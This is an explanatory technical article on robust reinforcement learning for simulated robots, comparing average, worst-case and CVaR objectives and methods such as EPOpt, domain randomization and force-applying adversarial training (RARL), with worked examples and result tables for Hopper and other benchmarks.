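# Robust reinforcement learning baselines: EPOpt, adversarial training and domain randomization compared on worst-case and average performance

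## Average, worst-case and tail performance in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. This takes thousands of attempts, many of which end badly, so engineers usually train robot controllers in a simulator before moving them to the physical robot. No simulator matches the robot and its surroundings exactly. A leg may be heavier than in the simulator, or the floor may grip less, and a robot whose controller fits the simulated values too closely can fall over. Robust reinforcement learning is the search for training methods that produce controllers that still work when masses, friction or outside forces differ from those in training.

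Robustness usually reduces performance in some conditions. For example, a controller that copes with a heavy robot on a slippery floor may move more slowly everywhere else. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the designer wants to maximize. Some methods maximize the average result over all the conditions the robot might meet. Others maximize the result in the worst condition, and a compromise between them maximizes the average over a chosen fraction of bad conditions. These objectives can rank the same controllers differently, so a comparison of robust methods is hard to interpret without knowing which objective each method maximizes and which one the test measures.

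### A hopping robot with uncertain mass and friction

Researchers model such tasks as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and a reward for every step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier.

A common test case is Hopper, a simulated one-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) uses it to test a method of training on the worst simulated environments. In this version, the state consists of twelve numbers for joint positions and velocities, and the actions are torques at three joints. Each step earns the forward speed, plus 1 for staying upright, minus 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and ends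 early if the torso drops below a height of 0.7. The return is the total reward for an episode. Standing still for all 1,000 steps would earn about 1,000, while a return above 2,500 roughly corresponds to hopping forward for the whole episode without falling.

A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. In this line of work, it is a neural network, often with random noise added to its output. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained theirs with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, adjusts the network so that actions from high-return episodes become more likely, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. Robust methods build on an ordinary algorithm like this, called the base learner, and work mostly by changing the environments that supply its data.

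The simulator settings that fix how the environment responds to actions are its dynamics parameters, and the nominal environment has all of them at their default values. The uncertainty set contains every combination that the policy is meant to withstand. For Hopper, Rajeswaran and colleagues let the torso mass range from 3 to 9 around a mean of 6, and the ground friction from 1.5 to 2.5 around a mean of 2. (They varied joint damping and inertia as well.)

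Let ξ be one combination of mass and friction, U the uncertainty set, and R(π, ξ) the expected return of policy π in the environment with parameters ξ. R averages over chance events within one environment, such as the starting position and the noise in the policy. The three objectives all use R but combine it differently across environments.

### The average and domain randomization

The simplest way to combine the returns is to take their mean. If D is a probability distribution over the uncertainty set, the average objective is

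average(π) = E[R(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from D.

Domain randomization maximizes the average return over the simulator settings it samples. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a random mass and friction and keeps them fixed until the episode ends. The base learner needs no change because the draw is another source of randomness, like the starting position. In the basic method, the policy does not receive the drawn values as input, so training favours movements that work across most of the range.

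In *RRLS*, a benchmark suite for robust reinforcement learning, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) describe domain randomization with a uniform distribution over the set. They note that it has a convincing record in applications but does not optimize worst-case performance. An environment with a probability of 2% has only 2% of the weight in the objective, so performing badly there can raise the average if it makes the robot slightly faster everywhere else. The result also depends on the distribution D. A uniform distribution puts much more weight on very heavy robots than a bell-shaped one around the default mass, so two people who both randomize the mass from 3 to 9 can train towards different policies.

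### The minimum and robust Markov decision processes

A designer who wants a guarantee for the whole uncertainty set looks at the lowest return instead:

worst(π) = min R(π, ξ), over all ξ in U.

Training then means finding the policy with the highest worst(π), a max-min problem. The objective requires only a list of what is possible, without probabilities, which is convenient when nobody knows how likely a heavy robot is.

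Control engineers were designing controllers against the most harmful disturbance long before deep learning. H-infinity control, the best-known theory of this kind, limits how far a disturbance of a given size can push a system off course. Morimoto and Doya (2000), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to a learning agent. In their method, an actor learns the best control while a disturber learns the worst disturbance. Both use a value function that accounts for how far the system strays and how large the disturbance is, so the disturber does best with disturbances that do much harm for their size. In the linear case, the learned policy matched the analytical H-infinity solution. On a nonlinear task, swinging a pendulum up to the vertical, their controller was robust to changes in the pendulum's weight and friction that a standard learner could not handle. The pendulum is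 a much smaller problem than Hopper, but most later experiments follow the same procedure of training against disturbances and then testing with altered physical parameters.

Training against pushes should help a policy handle a change in weight, because added mass affects motion in the same way as an extra force. Suppose a body of mass m moves vertically under a force F, and add an unknown mass Δm. Newton's law gives (m + Δm)·a = F − (m + Δm)·g, where a is the upward acceleration and g is gravity, which rearranges to m·a = F − m·g − Δm·(a + g). The heavier body therefore moves exactly as the original would with an extra downward force of Δm·(a + g). *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL; Pinto et al., 2017) also treats modelling errors as extra forces, and trains policies against an adversary that applies forces.

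Operations researchers came to the max-min problem by considering badly estimated probabilities. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, observed that the optimal policy of an MDP can be very sensitive to its transition probabilities, and that estimates of these probabilities are far from accurate in many practical problems. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a technical report that appeared as a journal article in 2005, assigned to each state and action a set of possible probability distributions over the next state. The resulting model is the robust Markov decision process.

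Iyengar proved that the main results of dynamic programming carry over if the uncertainty set is "rectangular", which means that the worst distribution for one state and action places no restriction on the worst distribution for another. The value v(s) of a state then satisfies

v(s) = maxₐ min Σ p(s′)·[r(s, a, s′) + γ·v(s′)],

where the minimum runs over the distributions p possible for that state and action, the sum runs over next states s′, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Repeated sweeps of this equation over all states converge to the solution, as they do for an ordinary MDP.

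Hopper does not fit this condition. Its torso has the same mass in every state, whereas a rectangular set would allow a mass of 9 in the air and 3 on landing. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, call such sets quite conservative because they ignore any relation between the transition probabilities of different states. However, Grand-Clément (2026), in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that for general uncertainty sets, which need not be rectangular, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

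Experimenters therefore estimate the minimum by running the finished policy on a finite grid of masses and frictions and reporting the lowest mean return. This estimate can be too high, because the true worst case may lie between grid points. It can also be too low, because each mean is a noisy estimate from a limited number of episodes, and the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to fall below the lowest true value.

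A more basic drawback of optimizing for the worst case is that a policy may give up performance in the vast majority of cases to improve it in one highly unlikely case (Rigter, 2022, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*). Rigter's alternative is a risk measure that takes probabilities into account.

### The worst fraction: conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a tail measure common in finance. At level ε, it is the average return over the worst fraction ε of cases. Rajeswaran and colleagues adopted it for EPOpt as a softer version of the max-min objective, where the cases are environments drawn from D.

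CVaR has a second definition, which makes its relation to the average and the minimum exact. Suppose there are finitely many environments, with probabilities wᵢ and returns Rᵢ. Grand-Clément gives the formula

CVaR(ε) = min Σ qᵢ·Rᵢ, over all weights q with 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ wᵢ/ε and Σ qᵢ = 1.

An adversary may reweight the environments to minimize the average, but may not raise any environment's weight by more than a factor of 1/ε.

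The two definitions agree because the adversary minimizes the average by giving the worst environment as much weight as its cap allows, then the next worst, and so on until the weights add up to 1. Any other choice would leave weight on a better environment that could be moved to a worse one, lowering the average further. Each environment's cap is 1/ε times its original probability, so the weights reach 1 when the original probabilities of the chosen environments add up to ε. The result is the ordinary average over the worst fraction ε, with an environment on the boundary counted in part.

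At ε = 1, no weight can rise above its original value, and since the weights must add up to 1, none can fall either. The result is the ordinary average, which is the objective of domain randomization. As ε shrinks, the caps loosen until the adversary can put all the weight on the worst environment, which gives the minimum. With finitely many environments, this happens once ε is no larger than the probability of the worst one. Over a continuous range of masses, CVaR only approaches the minimum as ε approaches zero, and environments to which D gives no probability at all do not affect it.

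CVaR at 30% is the average return over the worst 30% of cases. It is easy to confuse with the 30th percentile, which is the return below which those cases lie and doesn't measure how bad they are. The two values can be very different, as a small example shows.

### Ten environments and three policies

Imagine ten equally likely environments, say ten combinations of torso mass and friction, and three policies to choose from.

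| Policy | Returns | Average | CVaR at 20% | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 in eight environments, 10 in two | 82 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 80 in eight environments, 60 in one, 40 in one | 74 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 45 in all ten | 45 | 45 | 45 |

A designer who maximizes the average chooses policy A, one who maximizes CVaR at 20% chooses B, and one who maximizes the minimum chooses C. The reweighting formula gives the same figures. Every environment starts with a weight of 0.1, and at ε = 0.2 no weight may exceed 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The adversary therefore puts half the weight on each of the two worst environments, and policy B gets 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 50.

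Policy A also shows how misleading a percentile can be. Its 30th percentile is 100, its third-lowest return, but its CVaR at 30% is (10 + 10 + 100)/3 = 40.

Policy A has the highest CVaR when ε is above 60%, B from 60% down to about 13%, and C below that. The claim that a method "does better in the worst cases" therefore means little without the value of ε. Selecting by the minimum favors C, which illustrates Rigter's complaint. Compared with C, B scores 5 points lower in one environment and at least 15 points higher in each of the other nine.

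Suppose the returns stay the same, but the two bad environments now have a probability of 1% each and the other eight share the remaining 98%. The average of A rises to 98.2. Its CVaR at 20% rises from 10 to 91, because the bad environments now make up only a tenth of the worst 20%, and a designer who maximizes CVaR switches from B to A. The minimum does not depend on the probabilities, so C still has the highest. This is a drawback if the bad environments really are that rare, but useful if the 1% was a guess.

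### Parameters that stay fixed and parameters that change

So far each environment has kept the same mass and friction for a whole episode, which is called static uncertainty. Under time-varying uncertainty, the parameters may change at every step, within the same limits. For example, a robot's torso mass is normally static, but the friction under its foot changes when the robot steps from carpet to tile.

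The worst case over time-varying parameters is never better than the worst case over fixed ones, because the adversary can always keep the parameters constant, and it can be much worse. In a simplified version of an example in Grand-Clément, there are two rooms, and at every step a wind carries the agent to the left one or the right one. The agent starts on the left and earns a reward of 1 whenever a step leaves it in the same room. With a discount factor of 0.9, a wind that always blows left yields a return of 10, and one that always blows right yields 9 because the first step earns nothing. A wind that alternates, starting with right, moves the agent at every step and yields 0. Similarly, a policy that trains against a new mass at every step may give up return to guard against sequences that no real robot could produce.

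The other difference is memory. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0. The agent does not know which is which, and it returns to the start after each attempt. If it can react only to the current state, the best worst-case policy is to pick at random every time, for a discounted return of about 2.37 (with a discount factor of 0.9). A policy with memory picks at random once, observes the outcome and chooses correctly from then on, for about 4.29. This advantage exists only under static uncertainty. If an adversary can swap the two actions at every visit, the first outcome does not predict the next, and 2.37 is the best possible. The Hopper policies of Rajeswaran and colleagues take only the current state as input, so they cannot use earlier steps to work out how heavy the robot is.

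Grand-Clément shows that the two kinds of uncertainty coincide when the adversary sees the current state and action before it sets the next transition. The time-varying problem then has the same solution as a static problem over a larger, rectangular set. That set again includes the robot that weighs 9 in the air and 3 on landing, even if the designer started from a single unknown mass.

Errors in what the agent observes are a separate problem from changes in dynamics. If a sensor misreports the angle of the knee, the body responds to torques exactly as before, but the policy acts on a false state. Zouitine and colleagues treat attacks on observations separately from robustness to dynamics because such attacks hide the true state from the agent. EPOpt, RARL and domain randomization in the form described above all deal with dynamics. Disturbances to the agent's actions also count as changes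 in dynamics. If an adversary adds to the torque that the policy commands, the same command in the same state leads to a different next state, as it would with a heavier torso.

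## EPOpt: training on the worst fraction of simulated environments

EPOpt (Ensemble Policy Optimization) adds one step to domain randomization. It runs the policy in a batch of randomly drawn environments, then learns only from the episodes with the lowest returns. The parameter ε sets the fraction of episodes it keeps. At ε = 1 it keeps them all, which is ordinary domain randomization. The experiments of Rajeswaran and colleagues can therefore separate the benefit of training a policy in varied environments from the benefit of concentrating on the ones where it performs worst.

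EPOpt assumes that the experimenter can freely set the simulator's masses and frictions, and has reason to trust a distribution D over those settings. Rajeswaran and colleagues call D the "source distribution" and the environment where the policy must eventually work the "target". If D gives slippery floors almost no probability, the policy may never learn to handle them.

### One training iteration

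For Hopper, each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw 240 combinations of dynamics parameters from D.
2. Run the current policy for one episode in each of the 240 environments.
3. Sort the returns and find the ε-percentile, which at ε = 0.1 is the 24th lowest.
4. Pass the episodes at or below that return to the base learner, TRPO, for one update, and discard the rest.

The next iteration uses 240 new environments and the updated policy, so the tail changes. If heavy torsos caused most of the failures and the policy learns to carry them, environments with heavy robots leave the tail and ones with slippery floors may replace them. Rajeswaran and colleagues describe this as a form of adversarial training, although EPOpt does not train a separate adversary.

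Training was unstable when Rajeswaran and colleagues selected the worst episodes from the start. An untrained hopper falls over in nearly every episode, and the worst tenth contain hardly any actions that TRPO should make more likely. If the hopper manages two hops in a lucky episode, that episode is among the 216 the algorithm discards. The researchers therefore begin with a warm-up at ε = 1, which keeps every episode, and later switch to a smaller ε. In their comparison of ε settings, the warm-up took the first 100 of 200 iterations.

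Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues later analysed this problem in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and named it "blindness to success". Their example is a maze with a goal worth 16 points. The short path to the goal crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The long path gives better results in the worst 5% of cases. Early in training, however, the worst 5% of episodes are those in which the agent met the guard or never reached the goal, so a learner trained only on these gets no examples of the long path succeeding.

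In the extreme case, all the worst episodes have the same return and the gradient is zero. Greenberg and colleagues give an example in which the lowest 25% of a policy's returns are identical and the learner trains on the worst 5% of 400 episodes. Its probability of escaping the zero gradient within a million updates is below one in ten million. Their remedy resembles EPOpt's warm-up but lowers ε gradually. Hopper's returns vary continuously, so a gradient of exactly zero is unlikely, but the same shortage of good examples occurs.

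### Hard environments and unlucky episodes

Rajeswaran and colleagues define the objective as the CVaR of R(π, ξ), the expected return in each environment, so an environment belongs to the tail if the policy does badly there on average. But the algorithm runs each environment only once and ranks the single returns, which also depend on the starting position and the noise in the actions. An episode can therefore fall in the tail because the robot was heavy or because it stumbled in an easy environment.

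For example, suppose 24 of the 240 environments are hard and the policy always earns 1,500 in them. In each of the 216 easy environments, it has a 90% chance of earning 3,000 and a 10% chance of falling early, for a return of 500. The expected return in an easy environment is 2,750, so the worst 10% of environments are the 24 hard ones, and the CVaR in the stated objective is 1,500. But about 22 of the easy episodes end in a fall, so the 24 lowest returns come from about 22 falls and 2 episodes in hard environments. These returns average about 580, and with so few hard episodes, TRPO learns almost nothing about the hard dynamics from this batch.

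Running every environment ten times and ranking the averages would solve the problem, but it would take ten times as much simulation. An easy environment would have to produce six falls in ten runs to score as low as a hard one, and the probability of that is about 1 in 7,000. *Solving Bayesian Risk Optimization via Nested Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2020) develops a similar nested estimate, which runs several simulations for each draw of the uncertain parameters, and proves that it converges to the true CVaR gradient. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) also ranks the sampled models by their estimated expected cost.

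Training on unlucky episodes can still be useful, since a designer may want fewer falls whatever their cause. CVaR's adversary then reweights whole episodes, as *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, and it can make both bad luck and heavy robots more common.

The two objectives differ more when returns vary more within one environment. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that, for the final Hopper policy at ε = 0.1, the 10th percentile of returns within an environment was nearly equal to the mean. Chance therefore had little effect on returns by the end of training, though it probably had more earlier, when the policy still fell often.

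### Why the baseline matters

TRPO does not use raw returns. It subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the return to expect, so that an update favours episodes that went better than expected. For the average objective, the gradient is

∇average = E[(G − b)·∇log P(episode)],

where G is the return of one episode, b is the baseline, and ∇log P(episode) is the direction in which to change the network's weights to make that episode more likely. Any constant b gives the same expected gradient because the probabilities of all episodes always add up to 1. Adding the same amount to every return favours no episode over another. A good baseline only reduces the noise.

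For the CVaR of episode returns, the baseline also affects the direction of the gradient. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the formula

∇CVaR = E[(G − q)·∇log P(episode), given that G ≤ q],

where q is the return at the edge of the tail. The baseline has to be q because the tail always contains a fraction ε of all episodes. If an update makes an episode with a return of 400 rarer, episodes from the edge of the tail take its place. With q = 1,000, each replacement gains 600 points, which is q − G.

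Tamar and colleagues showed that an estimator without this baseline does not converge to the true gradient and that its error can be arbitrarily large. With the baseline, some bias remains because q is estimated from the same episodes. This bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of episodes.

EPOpt uses a different baseline, a linear estimate of the remaining reward fitted only to the tail episodes. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested how much this baseline matters. After 100 warm-up iterations with it, they switched to ε = 0.1 and continued training with and without it. Performance dropped very quickly without it. They saw this as support for the theory of Tamar and colleagues, but a baseline fitted to the tail lies near the middle of the tail rather than at its edge.

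Suppose two tail episodes return 400 and 800, and q is 1,000. The correct formula gives them weights of −600 and −200, so the update makes the actions in both episodes less likely. A baseline of 600, the mean of the two returns, gives weights of −200 and +200, so the update makes the second episode's actions more likely even though it was one of the bad episodes. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) cites EPOpt as a method that accepts a biased gradient to reduce noise.

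They also prove that the bias disappears if the tail consists of environments, ranked by expected return, instead of episodes. Although a policy affects how often it falls, it doesn't affect how often the simulator draws a heavy torso, so the probability of the tail environments stays the same when the policy changes. No correction at the edge of the tail is therefore necessary, and any baseline works. Their proof concerns policies that adapt to a new environment as they act, but this step requires only that the draw not depend on the policy. The objective that Rajeswaran and colleagues stated would therefore have allowed the baseline they used, but the single-episode ranking in their algorithm does not.

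### Results on Hopper and the half-cheetah

Rajeswaran and colleagues first varied only Hopper's torso mass. They trained three policies with plain TRPO, at masses of 3, 6 and 9, and one with EPOpt at ε = 0.1 on a bell-shaped distribution around 6. The TRPO policies became unstable at masses only slightly different from the ones they were trained on, and the robot fell when it tried to move forward. The EPOpt policy succeeded at almost every mass from 3 to 9, with almost no loss of return. The comparison shows that varied training helps, but without a policy trained at ε = 1, it can't show whether selecting the worst episodes helps further.

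The main experiments varied four parameters at once and did include ε = 1. They also used a second robot, the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner with 18 state variables and six joint torques. The source distributions were bell-shaped and cut off at the limits below.

| Parameter | Hopper: mean (range) | Half-cheetah: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 6 (3 to 9) | 6 (3 to 9) |
| Ground friction | 2 (1.5 to 2.5) | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.7) |
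| Joint damping | 2.5 (1 to 4) | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.5) |
| Joint inertia (armature) | 1 (0.5 to 1.5) | 0.125 (0.05 to 0.2) |

On both robots, the policy trained at ε = 0.1 performed well over a wide range of masses and frictions. For the half-cheetah, Rajeswaran and colleagues present the results only as a map of returns. For Hopper, they also trained policies at eight values of ε and one policy only at the mean parameters, each for 200 iterations, and tested them on a grid of parameters. The table shows most of their figures. The standard deviation and percentiles describe the spread of returns on the test grid.

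| ε | Mean | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2889 | 502 | 1662 | 2633 | 2841 | 2939 |
| 0.1 | 3063 | 579 | 1618 | 2848 | 3223 | 3286 |
| 0.2 | 3097 | 665 | 1527 | 1833 | 3259 | 3362 |
| 0.3 | 3121 | 706 | 1461 | 1635 | 3251 | 3395 |
| 0.4 | 3126 | 869 | 1013 | 1241 | 3114 | 3412 |
| 0.5 | 3122 | 1009 | 984 | 1196 | 1969 | 3430 |
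| 0.75 | 3133 | 952 | 1005 | 1516 | 2187 | 3363 |
| 1 | 3224 | 1060 | 1198 | 1354 | 1928 | 3461 |
| Mean parameters only | 1710 | 1140 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1323 |

Training on random environments alone raises mean performance from 1,710 to 3,224 and the 10th percentile from 414 to 1,354. Training on the worst 10% then raises the 10th percentile to 2,848 but lowers the mean by 5%, to 3,063. The whole gain in the mean therefore comes from randomization, while training on the worst 10% contributes more than half of the gain in the 10th percentile.

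The 10th percentile makes the improvement look more sudden than it is. Hopper mostly either keeps hopping, for a return around 3,000, or falls and earns much less, so the 10th percentile jumps once failures make up less than 10% of the test results. When ε falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the 10th percentile rises by 1,015 points but the 5th percentile by only 91. A more informative measure is the share of test results with a return below 2,500, which is roughly the mark for hopping through a whole episode. That share is between 25% and 50% at ε = 1 and between 5% and 10% at ε = 0.1.

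That is a large improvement in reliability, but the worst 5% of results are still at or below 1,618. The table also omits the minimum and the CVaR, so it does not directly measure what EPOpt maximizes.

### Very small values of ε and the cost of discarded episodes

Lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the mean by 174 points and the 10th percentile by 215. Part of this may be the intended tradeoff, because a smaller ε puts more weight on the very worst cases, and the 5th percentile rises from 1,618 to 1,662. But this 44-point gain is small compared with the losses of 382 points at the 25th percentile and 347 at the median.

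Noise is another likely cause. At ε = 0.05 each update uses only 12 episodes, so a handful of unlucky falls can make up much of the tail. Tamar and colleagues had already warned that the gradient estimate has high variance when ε is small, because it averages over only εN episodes. Greenberg and colleagues (2022) put the loss of sample efficiency at a factor of 1/ε, or 10 at ε = 0.1 and 20 at ε = 0.05.

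In a full training run, EPOpt simulates another 24,000 episodes after the warm-up, but it learns from only about 2,400 of them at ε = 0.1 and about 1,200 at ε = 0.05. To give TRPO 240 episodes per update at ε = 0.1, it would have to simulate 2,400 each time. The extra simulated episodes require only computing time, which Rajeswaran and colleagues reduced by running episodes in parallel, but that time grows quickly for robots that are slow to simulate.

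At ε = 0.4 and ε = 0.5, the 10th percentile is lower than at ε = 1. Small batches do not explain this dip, because each update still uses about 100 episodes or more. Random differences between training runs could, but the table does not include the spread over repeated runs needed to check. The drop from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.05 could also be random. The difference between ε = 1 and ε = 0.1 is better supported because the 10th percentile rises at every step from ε = 0.5 down to ε = 0.1.

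### When the target differs from the source distribution

A real robot will also differ from the simulator in ways that nobody thought to vary. To test this, Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a Hopper policy at ε = 0.1 with random friction, damping and inertia but a fixed torso mass of 6, then tested it at other masses. It worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than a policy trained on varied masses. A gait that can tolerate poor grip and stiff joints can apparently tolerate some extra weight too. Torso mass affects the robot's motion in a simple way, however, so the test provides little evidence about errors such as a delay in the motors.

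If the source distribution is badly wrong, EPOpt can adapt it with data from the target. The policy runs for one episode in the target, and the algorithm then weights a sample of candidate parameters by how well each one explains what happened. With S as the distribution from which it draws the candidates, the weight of a candidate ξ is proportional to

[D(ξ)/S(ξ)] × Π P(next state | state, action, ξ),

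where the product runs over all steps of the episode. This is Bayes' rule, with a correction for candidates that S draws more or less often than D would. The weighted candidates determine a new bell-shaped D, EPOpt trains the policy on it, and the cycle repeats.

A single episode can be very informative because it has up to 1,000 steps. If each observed step is 5% more probable at a mass of 4 than at a mass of 6, 100 steps favour the lower mass by a factor of about 130.

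Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this on a Hopper whose mass and friction were far from the bulk of the initial distribution. After ten rounds, the distribution matched the target accurately. The return passed 2,500 with 5 target episodes, and the policy was good after 11. Plain TRPO, starting from random weights, would have needed more than 20,000 target episodes to reach the same level.

That comparison counts only target episodes, but EPOpt also needs many simulated episodes to retrain its policy in each round. The target was itself a simulated Hopper, so some setting of mass and friction reproduced it exactly, whereas no setting would exactly reproduce a physical robot. Rajeswaran and colleagues also note that the sampling becomes computationally demanding as the number of uncertain parameters grows, and that adaptation is reliable only if the initial distribution gives the true values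 a reasonable probability.

Narrowing the distribution can also make the policy less conservative. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained across widely different dynamics may behave conservatively even on the nominal robot. For tasks that need precision, it recommends measuring the important dynamics first and randomizing only what remains uncertain. EPOpt's adaptation step does something similar automatically, but it starts with a wide distribution and narrows it as data arrive.

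### CVaR training after EPOpt

Most later work keeps the CVaR objective and tries to avoid throwing episodes away. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) combines a part that learns from all episodes to maximize average return with a part that adjusts the policy's behaviour where caution is necessary. This suits tasks such as driving, where a cautious driver and an average-maximizing one behave alike on an empty road.

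*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode but lowers any return above a cap to the cap. With a cap of 1,000, returns of 400, 800, 2,000 and 3,500 become 400, 800, 1,000 and 1,000. Training can then use the fact that the last two episodes went better than the first, which EPOpt's selection would discard, but raising their returns further does not increase the objective. Mead and colleagues prove that this objective leads to the best CVaR policy if the cap equals the ε-quantile of that policy's returns. Since nobody knows this value in advance, the algorithm moves the cap towards the current policy's quantile during training.

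Mead and colleagues compare return capping with CVaR-PPO, which is close to EPOpt without a warm-up. CVaR-PPO updates only on the worst episodes and uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler successor to TRPO. In a version of the guarded maze at ε = 0.05, two of six CVaR-PPO runs found the best CVaR policy, one settled on the risky short path, and three never learned to reach the goal. All six runs with return capping found the best policy. These tasks have random costs and rewards but no uncertain masses or friction, so they test the optimizer more than robustness to dynamics. Mead and colleagues also warn that a warm-up can fail, because the learner can get stuck on the average-maximizing policy when the cautious one is very different.

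If the experimenter controls the simulator, as EPOpt assumes, a more direct remedy is to draw hard environments more often. Robust Meta RL (RoML), a 2023 method from Greenberg and colleagues, repeatedly shifts the sampling distribution towards the environments with the lowest returns in each batch. It learns from every episode. Greenberg and colleagues applied it to meta-reinforcement learning algorithms, whose policies, unlike EPOpt's Hopper policy, use earlier steps to infer what kind of environment they are in.

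Greenberg and colleagues ran 18 experiments on simulated robots, with 30 training runs in each. RoML raised the average return over the worst 5% of environments in all 18 experiments, and the overall average in 5. On a half-cheetah with varying mass, it raised the tail average from 1,072 to 1,259. A version that discards all but the worst environments, as EPOpt discards episodes, scored 38 on the same task and failed in every half-cheetah experiment, even after long training. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that it may have failed because its effective batch was small.

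The newest methods predict which environments are hard. *Fast and Robust* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on model predictive task sampling (MPTS), which trains a small model on past pairs of simulator settings and returns. Before each iteration, the model estimates the return for a large pool of candidate environments, and the simulator runs only those with the lowest estimates. Qu and colleagues screen up to 64 times as many environments as they run. They also reward variety in the selection, because the candidates with the lowest estimates tend to cluster in one part of the range.

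Such a predictor is always slightly out of date because it learns from the policy's returns before its latest update, which may have changed which environments are hard. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, instead train their model to forecast the returns after the update. They tested it with domain randomization on two tasks, landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and reaching for a target with a robot arm (ErgoReacher). The figures are average returns over the worst 10% of environments, with standard errors over ten training runs.

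| Training method | LunarLander | ErgoReacher |
|---|---|---|
| Plain domain randomization | 185.5 ± 30.4 | 70.1 ± 1.4 |
| CVaR training on the worst environments | 96.8 ± 36.6 | 72.9 ± 1.0 |
| MPTS | 251.8 ± 4.1 | 75.7 ± 1.1 |
| Forecasting method of Wen and colleagues | 265.8 ± 2.1 | 78.3 ± 0.7 |

On LunarLander, training directly on the worst environments gave a lower tail average than plain randomization, even though it aims to maximize that average. The difference is about twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance, and on ErgoReacher direct training gave the higher tail average. Both methods that predict the hard environments did better than plain randomization on both tasks. In a separate test on a walking robot, the forecasting method took 8% more computing time than plain training, while direct CVaR training took 34% more.

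## RARL: training against an adversary that applies forces

EPOpt prepares a policy only for the simulator errors that the experimenter lists, and no list can cover every difference between a real robot and its simulator. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto and colleagues replaced the list with a second neural network, the adversary, which applies forces to the robot during training. They called the policy that controls the robot the protagonist. Their method, RARL, leaves the simulator's masses and friction at their default values.

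### Forces in place of masses and friction

If a simulator is wrong, the real robot accelerates differently from the simulated one, and an extra force on the simulated robot could make up the difference. Higher friction acts like a force at the point of contact opposing the motion, and added mass acts like the downward force Δm·(a + g) derived earlier. A policy that withstands every force up to some limit should therefore also withstand any modelling error equivalent to a force within that limit.

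This argument assumes that the adversary's force limit is high enough. If a torso weighs 9 kg instead of 6, the equivalent force is about 29 newtons while the robot stands still and about 88 newtons during a landing that accelerates the torso upwards at 2g. An adversary limited to 30 newtons could imitate the heavier robot when it stands but not during that landing.

The argument also assumes that the adversary applies forces at the right points. Pinto and colleagues chose these points by hand for each of their five simulated robots, all of which move in only two dimensions.

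| Robot | Where the adversary pushes | Numbers it chooses per step |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum (a pole on a cart) | Centre of the pole | 2 |
| Half-cheetah | Torso and both feet | 6 |
| Swimmer (three links in a thick fluid) | Centre of the body | 3 |
| Hopper | Foot | 2 |
| Walker (two legs) | Both feet | 4 |

On Hopper, the adversary pushes on the foot, where friction also acts, so it can imitate a change in friction quite directly. It can't exactly reproduce a heavier torso, because its pushes reach the torso only through the leg. A policy that copes with a heavier torso has therefore learned something more general than resistance to the pushes from training.

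The adversary picks a new force at every step, so RARL trains for time-varying uncertainty. The adversary can push the foot up at one step and down at the next, which a fixed error in mass would not do.

### The game and the training loop

At each step, both networks receive the same state s. The protagonist μ chooses the joint torques a¹, the adversary ν chooses the forces a², and the simulator computes the next state from both. The protagonist then earns the usual reward r and the adversary earns −r, which makes this a zero-sum game. The goal of training is the policy that achieves

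max over μ, min over ν, of E[Σ r(s, a¹, a²)],

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode. Pinto and colleagues aim for an equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing its own policy alone. Exact methods for finding one take time that grows exponentially with the number of actions, so RARL alternates between two phases:

1. Freeze the adversary, run episodes, and update the protagonist with TRPO to raise the return. Repeat for a set number of updates.
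2. Freeze the protagonist, run new episodes, and update the adversary with TRPO to lower the return, again for a set number of updates.

The two phases repeat until training ends. The adversary has to keep learning because the protagonist could otherwise specialize in one fixed pattern of pushes, though even a learning adversary does not fully prevent this.

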